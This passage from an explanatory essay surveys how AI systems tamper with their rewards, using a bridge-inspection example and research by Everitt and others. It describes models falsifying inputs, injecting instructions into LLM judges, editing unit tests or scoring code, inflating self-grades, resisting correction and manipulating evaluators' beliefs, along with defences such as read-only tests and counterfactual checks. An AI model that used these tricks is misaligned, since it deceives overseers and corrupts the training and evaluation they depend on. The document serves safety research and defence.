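An invented test report is harder to classify, because whether it is a false claim or input tampering depends on how the evaluator gets test results. Suppose the answer cites an ultrasonic test that nobody carried out, complete with a date and readings. If the inspectors do all the testing and file every result, she can search the files and find no such report. The model has then made a false claim, though a more persuasive one than a bare number. But if the model runs the testing software itself and she learns the results only from its answer, its report is her evidence.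 The designers are relying on the model to pass on what the software returned, so inventing a result breaks the link that L represents and is input tampering.

Agents that use tools often report on their own work in this way, and researchers have begun to build tests for it. Part of *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, tests whether agents fabricate tool results, conceal failures or offer unsupported evidence that they have finished a task. In some tasks in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), the agent cannot open the type of file it was told to use, and the test is whether it switches to another local source without telling the user. An undisclosed switch could mislead the engineer even if every number in the answer were genuine, because she might mistake measurements from an old inspection for this year's.

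The altered inspection file is the clearest case of input tampering. The file now agrees with the model's claim, so checking it more carefully makes the evaluator more confident in a false conclusion. To detect the tampering, she would need evidence the model could not alter, such as a paper copy or a new measurement.

When the evaluator is a language model, an answer can also include text meant to set the score directly by addressing the grader. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It can work because the grader receives its instructions and the answer as one stretch of text, and may treat part of the answer as an instruction. Neither the file nor the grader's parameters change, so the route is A→E→J→R, as in gaming. But any designer would include among the intended conditions that the grading instructions come from the designers. Text that displaces those instructions breaches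 that condition. It also makes the score independent of the evidence, much as the photograph makes the image independent of the diamond. That seems enough to count it as input tampering, although Everitt and colleagues' definition was not written with such graders in mind.

### Rewards based on the whole history

A reward function cannot distinguish fake diamonds from real ones if its only input is the latest view of the grid. Including every past action in the input makes the fakes detectable, because the agent has to step on a particular square to create one.

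*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives a short proof that a suitable reward function exists. If there is at least one history in which the agent behaves as the user intends, designers could in principle reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is one of these. The best policy would then be to behave as intended. Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to input tampering. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a function that rewards the agent only for following that policy avoids the problem. In the grid, this function would reward the agent only for stepping up, stepping right and stopping.

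The proof does not show how to find such a function. Everitt and colleagues concede that programming the right behaviour directly would usually be easier than writing a reward for exactly that behaviour. A useful reward function has to recognise many good histories, including some that nobody thought of. Leike and colleagues suggest learning the function from human feedback, but a learned function may lack the capacity to represent the right rule, need more data than people can supply, or generalise badly to unfamiliar behaviour.

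In the bridge example, scoring based on history would mean that the engineer, or a program working for her, reviews the model's commands as well as its answer. The reviewer can easily spot a single command that writes to the measurement table, but not a change to one cell partway through a long clean-up script. The record of commands also has to be stored where the model cannot edit it, or the model could falsify the record as well as the measurements.

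*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) poses a related detection problem, using four text datasets in which a system may have manipulated several measurements at once to create an illusion of success. A detector can learn from a limited set of trusted examples, where overseers understand the actions well enough to avoid tampering. It must then decide which apparent successes were real in a wider set, where tampering sometimes occurred but nobody knows in which cases. An engineer would face the same difficulty with her inspection files, because the scripts she understands are probably not the ones that most need checking.

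Rewards based on history do not protect the scoring rule itself, because once an agent has replaced the reward function, the original can no longer penalise it for doing so.

### Rewards based on the agent's beliefs

A model that changes 90 millimetres to 9 presumably still represents the crack as 90 millimetres long. If the score depended on what the model believed about the crack, falsifying the table would gain it nothing. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed rewards of this kind, which Everitt and colleagues write as

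R_t = R(B_t; Θ^R)

B_t is the agent's belief state, which summarizes what it has inferred from its actions and observations so far. Θ^R specifies the reward function. Observations still matter, but only because they inform the beliefs.

Hibbard's main example is a world of three true-or-false variables that follow a fixed rule, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite value. The agent can observe two of the variables and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite both observations with values of its choice, which gives it a delusion box. Hibbard proves that an agent with the right model of this world will not use the box. Without real observations, it would miss the random changes, guess less accurately and earn less.

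The proof depends on the randomness. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its reward gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate. He also acknowledges that he argues from examples and does not prove the result for a broad class of agents.

Designers must also specify the goal before they know what the agent's model of the world will look like. Hibbard imagines a reward of 1 when a man named John Smith is healthy. The agent then has to find whatever in its learned model corresponds to John Smith and his health, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself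 while trying to dry his hair.

A reward function can misread even an accurate predictive model. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model might encode this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first encoding would encourage the opposite behaviour under the second. Further training could therefore reverse the agent's goal by changing the encoding, even if the world stayed the same. An agent that foresees this may have an incentive to prevent its predictive model from changing.

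They show that this incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its current predictive model will stay in use, provided that the reward function is fixed and the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, the agent might game the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets. The agent's beliefs are also limited by its evidence, so if nothing in its history reveals whether the beam is sound, its belief state won't either.

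To use this method with a language model, designers would have to read the model's beliefs from its internal state. If they asked the model how long the crack was, they would be scoring another answer.

### Scoring against a false reference answer

With an automated judge, designers can test directly whether a score depends on the evidence, by changing the evidence and scoring the answer again. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, do this for questions with a known correct answer, called the reference. They define a blind attack as a way of producing a submission from the question alone, such that the judge's verdict does not depend on the reference:

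verdict ⊥ reference | question, submission

One method for detecting input tampering has the judge mark each submission twice, first against the true reference answer and then against a deliberately false one. For a question about the name of a singer's backing group, the false reference might be "Penguin". An honest correct answer should pass the first time and fail the second. If a submission passes both times, the system reports an attack, and if it fails the first time, the system marks it wrong.

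Liu and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of six datasets. For each of the 600 questions, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack. Early trials had suggested that recent models were fairly resistant to direct prompt injection, so the team used a subtler attack in which the submission only reworded the question.

| Judge | Attacks accepted, true reference only | Attacks accepted, both references | Correct answers reported as attacks |
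|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 575 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 371 | 127 | 17 |
| Gemma 12B | 481 | 15 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 466 | 265 | 80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 523 | 33 | 375 |

Each figure is out of 600. The method worked almost perfectly with the three strongest judges and poorly with some of the smaller ones. Llama accepted few attacks in the end, but it also reported most of the correct answers as attacks. Llama was a poor judge to begin with. It accepted 502 of the 600 wrong answers when it had only the true reference.

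These results are less impressive than they look because the ordinary prompt told the judge to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against o1, but o1 may simply have been a capable model following a badly written instruction. That would also explain why GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, resisted the attack better, though Liu and colleagues attribute this to its more limited grasp of language.

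The prompt with the false reference also included an explicit instruction to accept a submission that rephrased the question. A judge that followed this instruction would flag this attack whether or not the false reference had any effect. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about other attacks, and Liu and colleagues call for tests on more complex and varied ones.

The same kind of test can be used without a reference answer. The cracked beam has none, but a designer could give an automated judge a copy of the inspection file with the crack length changed to 200 millimetres. If the reassuring answer still earned a 9, the judge could not be using the file properly. In the reading task of Wen and colleagues, the reward models never received the story, so a similar swap would have exposed the problem by leaving their scores unchanged.

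However, the swap would not expose the falsified table. A judge that compares the answer with the file will give a high score when the table lists 9 millimetres and a low one when it lists 200, as an honest evaluation should. To catch the falsification, someone has to compare the table with a copy that the model could not edit.

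## Feedback tampering: changing how the score is produced or recorded

Even if nobody can alter the inspection file and the engineer rightly gives a poor answer a 4, training may still use a different number, because her score passes through a program and a log, and often trains a reward model.

An answer can tamper with its score by editing the scoring program, overwriting the recorded score in the log, or altering the data from which a reward model learns the scoring rule, such as a store of past ratings. Overwriting one score distorts one training update, while editing the program distorts every update until somebody notices. Altered ratings have no effect until somebody next trains the reward model on them, which may be months later.

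Everitt and colleagues group all of these as reward function tampering. They use "feedback tampering" more narrowly, for interference with the training or updating of the reward function. Their hypothetical example is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which always gives the maximum reward. Interference with the program or its output is often called wireheading, and they compare it to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains pressed a button to stimulate themselves and forgot to eat. Feedback tampering in the broader sense covers both kinds of interference, because in either case the score can be wrong even when the engineer's judgement is sound.

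### A gridworld with two reward functions

The usual model of reinforcement learning has one reward function. To describe tampering, Everitt and colleagues need two. At time t the agent receives the observed reward

R_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_t)

while the intended reward is

R\*_t = R(S_t; Θ^R_\*)

S_t is the state of the world at time t, Θ^R_t is the set of parameters of the rule in use at that time, and Θ^R_\* is the set of parameters of the rule the user wants. The next rule, Θ^R_{t+1}, depends on the current rule, the intended rule, the state and the agent's action, so the user can correct the rule and the agent can interfere with it.

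In the grid with rocks and diamonds, the parameters are two numbers:

R_t = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the grid starts with these reversed. The table shows how the reward changes when the agent visits the user or steps on a switch.

| Rule in use | Θ_diamond | Θ_rock | Reward for one diamond | Reward for one diamond and one rock |
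|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| After a visit to the user | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| After one step on the diamond switch, without a visit | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |

A standard agent maximises the reward it expects to receive. It can set the rewards for each diamond and each rock to +1 by keeping away from the user and flipping the diamond switch once. If it then pushed one diamond and two rocks into the goal area, it would receive a reward of 3, while the intended reward would be −1.

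In this grid's diagram, the intended path is A₁→S₂→R₂, and the tampering path is A₁→Θ^R₂→R₂, which corresponds to A→F→R in the bridge case. If the initial rule already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing from the tampering path.

### When an answer can reach the scoring rule

A written answer, such as a paragraph about a beam, cannot edit a log if the model has no tools and a fixed program treats the answer as plain characters. In that case, the diagram has no arrow A→F. Developers add the arrow, usually for good reasons, when they give the model tools, run its output as code, or train later graders on ratings of its earlier answers.

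The simplest case is a model that uses tools to tamper with its score. METR, an organisation that tests models on software and AI research tasks, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code instead of solving the problem in its post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR found that some models modified the tests or the scoring code. When asked, the models disavowed such strategies.

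A model without tools can still tamper with its score if the grader runs its answer as code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) reports examples from programming tasks. A unit test, a small piece of code that checks a program, might require a function to return 5. Some models instead returned an object of a new type and defined equality for that type so that every comparison came out true, which made the program pass. This changes no files, but the comparison that produces the score no longer checks the answer, which seems enough to count as changing the rule. A function that recognises the test's input and returns 5 only for that input is gaming rather than tampering, because the comparison still works.

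The route through ratings takes two rounds. In the first, the engineer scores an answer A₁, and her rating goes into a store. Developers then train a reward model on the store. In the second round this reward model, which is part of F₂, scores a new answer A₂ without her. Two paths lead from the first answer to the second score:

A₁ → E₁ → J₁ → F₂ → R₂

A₁ → F₂ → R₂

On the upper path, the engineer reads and judges A₁, and the reward model learns from her judgement, as the designers intend. It also learns her mistakes, such as favouring a confident tone. On the lower path, a command in A₁ changes the stored rating from 4 to 10. The reward model then learns to give answers like A₁ a 10, so later answers about other bridges score higher without any further command. An answer that changed the engineer herself would add a path through her standing state.

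Whether the model has an incentive to influence F₂ depends on which scores count. In the simple policy-gradient update, only R₁ determines how strongly training reinforces A₁, and F₂ cannot affect R₁. But a system that maximised R₁ + R₂ could gain from tampering with F₂.

A loop can build up without any such incentive. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention creatures. New models were then fine-tuned on their outputs, and several models became fixated on creatures. This loop ran through example outputs rather than ratings, and it could have formed without any model planning it.

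### Planning with the current rule

Designers can isolate or encrypt the scoring process, but Everitt and colleagues doubt that these protections will keep working as AI systems become more capable. They would rather change what the agent maximises, so that it would gain nothing by tampering even if it could.

One such design, current-reward-function optimisation, goes back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007 on agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. At time k, the agent judges every future it imagines by the rule in use at time k. It maximises

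Σ R(S_t; Θ^R_k) instead of Σ R(S_t; Θ^R_t)

Flipping a switch changes how the agent will value rocks later, but the agent plans with its current values, which no action can change retroactively.

The rule may still change over time, and then the agent may undo its own work. It could push rocks into the goal area, then push them out to make room for diamonds once the user has corrected the rule. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency. The agent's behavior in the grid depends on whether it takes this into account when it plans.

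An agent that plans for future changes to its rule predicts that it would stop gathering rocks after a correction. That is a loss under its present rule, so it protects the rule. In the grid, it gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the switches. It doesn't inflate its reward, but it does evade correction, which the designers also count as tampering.

The agent's only incentive regarding the rule is to preserve it, if three assumptions hold. The rule must affect the world only through the agent's actions, it must carry no information about how the world will change, and the reward for a state must depend on the state, not on which rule is in use when the state occurs. These assumptions are easy to overlook. If other parties can inspect the rule, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, the agent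 may make the change to see the reaction.

The other version plans as though it will always act on its present rule, so it has no incentive to protect or alter the rule. This result does not depend on the assumption about information. In the grid, the agent sets off to gather rocks, crosses the user's square because it is on the way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds instead.

This result depends partly on the layout. An agent that is indifferent to the switches has no reason to step on them or avoid them, so it would presumably walk over a switch that lay on the shortest path to the rocks. Everitt and colleagues present the choice between the two versions as a question of priorities. An agent that plans for changes to the rule protects it from accidents, while one that ignores them leaves the user free to change it.

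Both versions assume an agent that plans with an explicit reward function. When a policy-gradient method trains the engineer's model, the model doesn't need to plan with such a function, because the update uses the number in the log.

### Learning the rule that the user intended

A current-reward-function agent pursues the wrong goal until somebody corrects it. Two other designs direct the agent at a rule that it cannot affect.

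In direct learning, the agent tries to maximise the intended reward, R(S_t; Θ^R_\*). It doesn't know Θ^R_\*, so it gives each candidate a probability and revises these by Bayes' rule as data D arrive from the user:

P(Θ^R_\* | D, actions) ∝ P(Θ^R_\*) × P(D | Θ^R_\*, actions)

The agent's actions cannot affect Θ^R_\*, which is fixed from the start. The data matter only as evidence about it, so the agent's only possible incentive is to make them more informative. This requires the same three assumptions as before, applied to the user's data instead of the rule. In the grid, an agent that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and gathers them. It would not revise its estimate based on information from a source it knew to be untrustworthy.

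Forging a score does not help such an agent, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose the model starts out 50% confident that the engineer wants answers to put safety first and 50% confident that she wants them to keep the bridge open. A 10 then appears in the log for a reassuring answer. If she would type a 10 with probability 0.9 when she wants the bridge open, and 0.1 when she wants safety first, the model should now be 90% confident that she wants it open. But if the model's own command wrote the 10, it would appear in the log whatever she wants, so both probabilities are 1 and the model's confidence stays at 50%.

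This works only if the term P(D | Θ^R_\*, actions) accounts for forgery. The designers have to specify that term, because the agent never observes Θ^R_\* and so cannot learn it from experience. One option is to assume that people act roughly rationally, given their goals. A 10 that the agent forged may not fit that assumption, and if the agent treated it as the engineer's own score, it would learn a false goal.

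The second design, the counterfactual reward function, avoids this problem. The agent estimates what the rule would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, π_safe, and maximises that rule. In the grid, π_safe might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the rule would then have rewarded diamonds. Flipping the switches in the real grid does not change what would have happened under π_safe, so the agent gathers diamonds however the switches are set.

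The three assumptions about the rule apply here too, and the process by which users change the rule must work the same way in the real and the imagined case. The calculation can require a lot of computing power, and the agent may disregard a genuine correction. For example, if one of the agent's answers shows the engineer a gap in her scoring rule and she fixes it, the agent might ignore the improvement because she would have left the rule alone under a policy that never gives such answers.

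Both designs leave the agent with reasons to seek information, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. As a safeguard, they suggest an agent that ignores possible changes to its learning process, so that the user can replace the process if it goes wrong. Related methods, such as decoupled approval, rely on feedback about hypothetical behaviour.

These results are about ideal planners, and Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to turn them into practical algorithms. The experiments on language models mostly concern what happens without such algorithms.

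### Language models that interfere with their scoring

In an early experiment from 2024, Denison and colleagues showed in controlled training that rewarding simpler forms of gaming can generalise to reward tampering, according to *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested what happens when language models can set their own recorded score. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in a sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1, and that grade became its reward. In another, the model also graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In a third, it did not grade itself.

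When the self-grade was the reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy stayed around 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward was external and Llama did not grade itself. Accuracy here measures overlap with a reference summary, so low figures are normal, but the difference is clear. Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so more than half of the inflation was overconfidence that was present even when high grades earned no reward. On film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, the gap was only about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic too, but still got 75% of the answers right.

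Training found this route, which is unsurprising because a grade of 1 was always available and always gave the highest reward. The experiment does not show that a model that could do the task would instead look for a longer route through files and programs.

Zhong and colleagues altered the unit tests in two coding benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require incompatible results. They instructed models to follow the specification, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and report any flawed test, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve real software with many files, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9% of the one-off versions of tasks from LiveCodeBench,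 which are simpler.

Much of this cheating is gaming, which leaves the scoring process unchanged. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, for example, OpenAI's models mostly wrote special cases to satisfy the tests. Anthropic's Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests instead, and these edits made up more than 79% of their successful cheats on the conflicting tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about half of the conflicting tasks, so it probably edited the tests in around 40% of them.

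A programmer who finds two contradictory tests might reasonably fix one, and Phan and colleagues point out that inconsistent tests can prompt models to make repairs and disclose them. A disclosed edit is much less worrying than a secret change to a log, but in this case the instructions had forbidden even disclosed edits.

Models seem to edit tests far less often when an honest solution exists. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems, with the test files in the same folder as the solution. On the 145 problems with fair tests, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code never modified the test files. Google's Gemini CLI did so once, though its solution to that problem was correct. Gemini also deleted test files in 3.4% of cases, apparently to tidy up after passing.

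Longer tasks produce more tampering, at least in some models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) had 13 models do multi-step work with data, logs and code. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model. Tampering, such as editing a verifier or a scoring script, is one of six kinds of exploit that Thaman counts. It was the most common kind for OpenAI's o3, which used exploits in 11.8% of its runs. In a typical example of the reasoning, a model noted that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speed-up without making the code much faster. Across all models, skipping required work and reading leaked answers accounted for more than half of the exploits, so the tampering rate was well below the overall exploit rate.

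A single tampering rate for a model means little without the task and the context, including what the model has seen before. *The Memory Trap* (2026) uses *ImpossibleBench* tasks to study agents that carry over memories of earlier, harmless sessions. With such memories, Claude Opus 4.8 modified tests in 68% of sessions, up from 21% without them. For Claude Fable 5, the rate rose only from 11% to 14%. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that one model frequently cheated on impossible tasks involving a single function but did not modify tests.

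A high overall rate of cheating is also weak evidence of tampering. Phan and colleagues tested nine current agents and found cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. But most of their tests looked for agents that read an answer or a grading rubric they were not supposed to see, which changes neither the scoring rule nor the record. Reward gaming in this wider sense can still have serious consequences. They cite an incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation compromised research infrastructure and then breached another company, Hugging Face, with reward gaming as a contributing factor.

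Restricting access reduces the problem considerably. When Thaman protected the files that affect scoring, limited what agents could read, and added stricter checks, the average exploit rate across all six kinds of exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero but also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing them to cheat. Letting models flag a task for human attention and stop also helped some of them. GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

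*Truthgate* advises against scoring agents on anything they control, including tests in their workspace, logs they write and transcripts stored where they work. To follow this advice, the engineer would keep her scores out of any folder the model can write to. Read-only files are not enough when the grader runs the model's code, because that code can return an object that makes every comparison come out true. A grader could block this trick by accepting only plain numbers. The model would then have to supply the number the test expects, by solving the problem or by writing a special case for the test.

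## Evaluator-state tampering: changing the person or model that judges

Even if the model can't reach the inspection file or the scoring program, the engineer has to read its answer, and reading it can change her. Her standing state, H, consists of her beliefs about the subject, trust in the system, preferences, standards and mood. An answer could raise its own score by changing any of these.

### Five parts of the evaluator's state

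| Part of H | What the answer does | Why its score rises | Other scores that would rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the subject | claims, falsely, that cracks in this steel stop growing at 100 millimetres | a reassuring conclusion now seems correct | reassuring answers about similar cracks, whoever writes them |
| Trust in the system | invents a record of past assessments that inspectors confirmed | she doesn't open the file and misses an error | anything she knows this model wrote |
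| Preferences | dwells on the ambulances that a closure would delay | she cares more about keeping the bridge open | answers that keep bridges open |
| Standards | claims that experts normally leave out the load calculation | she stops deducting points for a missing calculation | answers without calculations |
| Mood | praises her last report | she reads generously | whatever she scores that afternoon |

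Trust differs from the rest because it raises the score by removing a check. If she no longer opens the file, an error in the crack length doesn't lower the score. If her preferences change, she may accept more risk for the sake of the ambulances without changing her beliefs about the crack. If her standards change, she notices the missing calculation but no longer thinks it matters.

Some of these changes are legitimate. If the ambulances really do face a long detour, an engineer who had overlooked it has learned something relevant.

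### Within one answer and across many

An answer can change its reader while she is still reading. If the praise comes in the first paragraph, it may put her in a generous mood before she reaches the weight limit. The route is A→E→H→J→R, and the same answer that changed her state gets the higher score. Any system that learns from scores given after reading can gain in this way, even if its training counts only the current answer's score.

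The change can also outlast the answer. If the first answer convinces her that such cracks are harmless, she may still believe it next month, when she scores an answer about another beam:

A₁ → E₁ → H₁ → H₂ → J₂ → R₂

As with altered ratings, a system has an incentive to use this route only if its objective credits A₁ with R₂. The simple policy-gradient update does not do this. A system that maximises the sum of one person's scores over a month has the incentive, and so does a recommender system trained on long-run engagement. A chat assistant that receives a single rating at the end of a long conversation also has the incentive within that conversation, because an early message can influence the user's rating twenty messages later.

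Under the simple update, a lasting change in the evaluator can cancel an answer's gain. Suppose that praise in one answer adds 2 points to everything the engineer scores for the rest of the afternoon, and that all the answers to a question deserve a 5. If she reads the flattering answer last, it gets a 7 against a baseline of 5, and training reinforces it. If she reads it first, the other answers also get a 7, so the baseline is 7 and R − b is zero.

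Lasting changes to the evaluator can shape training even when the AI has no incentive to cause them. Once the engineer believes such cracks are harmless, she scores reassuring answers higher. Training then produces more reassuring answers, and reading them may strengthen her belief.

### When the intended reward can change

The designs in the work of Everitt and colleagues that protect the scoring rule assume that what the user wants stays fixed. A post on the forum LessWrong, *An investigation into when agents may be incentivized to manipulate our beliefs*, drops that assumption. It uses "belief tampering" for actions that change the beliefs of people involved in training in unintended ways. The parameters of the intended reward now carry a time index, and the next value depends on the current value, the state of the world and the agent's action:

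θ\*_{t+1} ~ P(θ\*_{t+1} | θ\*_t, s_t, a_t)

The rule that the agent actually uses follows the person's wishes, though the agent may also influence it directly:

θᴿ_{t+1} ~ P(θᴿ_{t+1} | θ\*_{t+1}, θᴿ_t, s_t, a_t)

According to the post, a separate node for the person shows when an agent might have reason to lie to her. Without that benefit, the first equation could seem unnecessary, because the rule in use already depended on the agent's actions.

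The main result concerns direct learning, the design that makes forged scores worthless to the agent by aiming at the intended reward itself. That protection relies on the agent being unable to affect its target. With a changeable person, the reward at step 2 is R(s₂; θ\*₂), and the diagram contains a new path:

A₁ → θ\*₂ → R₂

The agent can now earn reward by changing the world to match what the engineer wants or by changing what she wants. If she wants an expensive repair to the beam, the agent could arrange it or talk her out of wanting it. Once talked out of it, she sincerely prefers to leave the beam alone. Her 10 is accurate evidence of that preference, so discounting forged evidence does not help.

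An agent that plans with its current rule, and expects that rule to change, has an incentive to influence people not to correct it. In the post's example, an AI chief executive has shareholders who at first want only profit but would also want lower emissions if they learned how much the company pollutes. To keep its present goal, the AI might give them false emissions data or try to persuade them that global warming isn't real. An agent that ignores future changes to its rule has no such incentive, but it may behave erratically when the rule changes.

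Optimising the rule that would have resulted from a fixed, harmless policy also removes the incentive to manipulate people, but only if the agent can predict how their beliefs would have developed under that policy. Data for such predictions is scarce, and collecting it might expose people to the manipulation the designers want to prevent. The post suggests that training a fresh model after each round of feedback would stop actions from affecting later rewards.

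*Reward hacking from a causal perspective* finds that scalable oversight, in which the human evaluator receives advice about the agent's behaviour, also leaves the agent with an incentive to deceive or manipulate her.

The forum post calls its argument a rough sketch, and its author had run no experiments to test it. The post also treats a path through a variable as proof of an incentive, although Everitt and colleagues showed only that a path makes an incentive possible.

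More seriously, the post equates the intended reward with the person's beliefs. If an answer falsely convinces the engineer that cracks stop growing at 100 millimetres, she still wants a safe bridge but is mistaken about which answer will give her one. An agent that aims at a safe bridge gains nothing from that mistake. The argument therefore holds for changes in what she ultimately wants, but it holds for changes in her factual beliefs only if the designers define the intended reward as whatever she would currently approve.

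### Initial, current and final preferences

If preferences can change, designers have to decide which ones should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that the verdict on an influence depends on whether it is judged by the person's preferences from before, during or after the interaction. In their model, θ_t is the person's cognitive state at time t, including anything that affects how they evaluate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it corresponds closely to H. Each action can change both the world and the person, and the same event can earn different rewards depending on the person's cognitive state.

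In their main example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially dislikes them, so the first exposure earns −100. But it turns him into a believer, so each further exposure earns +100.

| Preferences that judge every step | Quantity the system maximises | Verdict if Bob starts as a non-believer |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ₀) | never expose him |
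| Current | Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_t) | expose him if there are at least three steps |
| Final | Σ R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}; θ_H) | expose him, even if there is only one step |

The subscript H is the number of steps. With current preferences, three exposures earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system recovers the initial loss. With final preferences, there is no initial loss, because the converted Bob also approves of the exposure that converted him.

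Optimising for Bob's initial preferences looks safe in this table, but the result depends on what those preferences are. If he is already a believer, the system keeps exposing him, and if he loses interest, it converts him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. In the bridge case, a model that optimised for the engineer's standards from her first year at work would keep producing answers to suit them after she had learned better.

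Judging outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also favour changing the person. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life, which scores −10 per step under his new preferences. By the standard of his original ambition, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there.

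Common training methods implicitly choose among these options. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems resemble the second row, because each click reflects the user's state at that moment. Learning a reward model and then optimising it can resemble the first row. They compare standard RLHF to the last row, because people judge a response after reading it. The engineer likewise scores the answer after it has influenced her, so any successful persuasion counts in its favour. These correspondences are approximate, since real training differs from the model in many details.

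The mathematics does not determine which preferences should count. If the exposures were physiotherapy exercises that Bob dreaded at first and later valued, the same numbers would apply, but most people would approve of the influence. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. One of them requires every version of the person to prefer the system's behaviour to its doing nothing. The two versions of Bob disagree, so under that objective the system can only do nothing.

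They also examine how a system's horizon, the number of steps over which it optimises, affects its incentives. A short horizon rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon to carry out, and it can make slow influence not worth the reward lost at first. For a simple class of cases, in which the person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first, they prove that influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, provided the influenced state yields a higher long-run average reward than never influencing the person.

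But a short horizon can also encourage influence whose drawbacks appear later. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user distrust later recommendations, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Shortening the horizon to a single answer therefore removes the incentive to change the evaluator to raise later scores (A₁→H₂→R₂), but the system still gains as much from the flattering first paragraph.

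### Experiments that measured changed beliefs

These arguments assume that an AI system can change the person who evaluates it. Three studies from 2026 support part of that assumption by measuring people's beliefs before and after they talked to a language model. None tested whether the change in belief led people to score the model's answers higher.

The largest study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), included nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their belief about a question of public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it the goal but told it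 not to deceive. A control group read one-sided information cards instead. Everyone then rated their belief again and had the chance to make commitments, including one involving money.

The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, though results differed between subjects and countries. How often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people, so counting suspicious phrases in an answer may be a poor way to estimate its effect on the engineer.

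*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with more ordinary questions. In the study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on matters such as investing, loneliness and data privacy. The model had no hidden incentive, a harmful one (such as selling something) or one meant to benefit the user. In some conditions, it also used the participant's personal profile. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after 5 to 10 exchanges with the model.

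Four published methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Direct predictions by language models correlated better, at about 0.3 to 0.5, but some models systematically overestimated the change and others underestimated it. One of the statements used to measure belief was that AI can provide emotional or mental health support, which comes close to measuring trust in the system. Participants also evaluated their conversational partner, but the main outcome was the change in belief.

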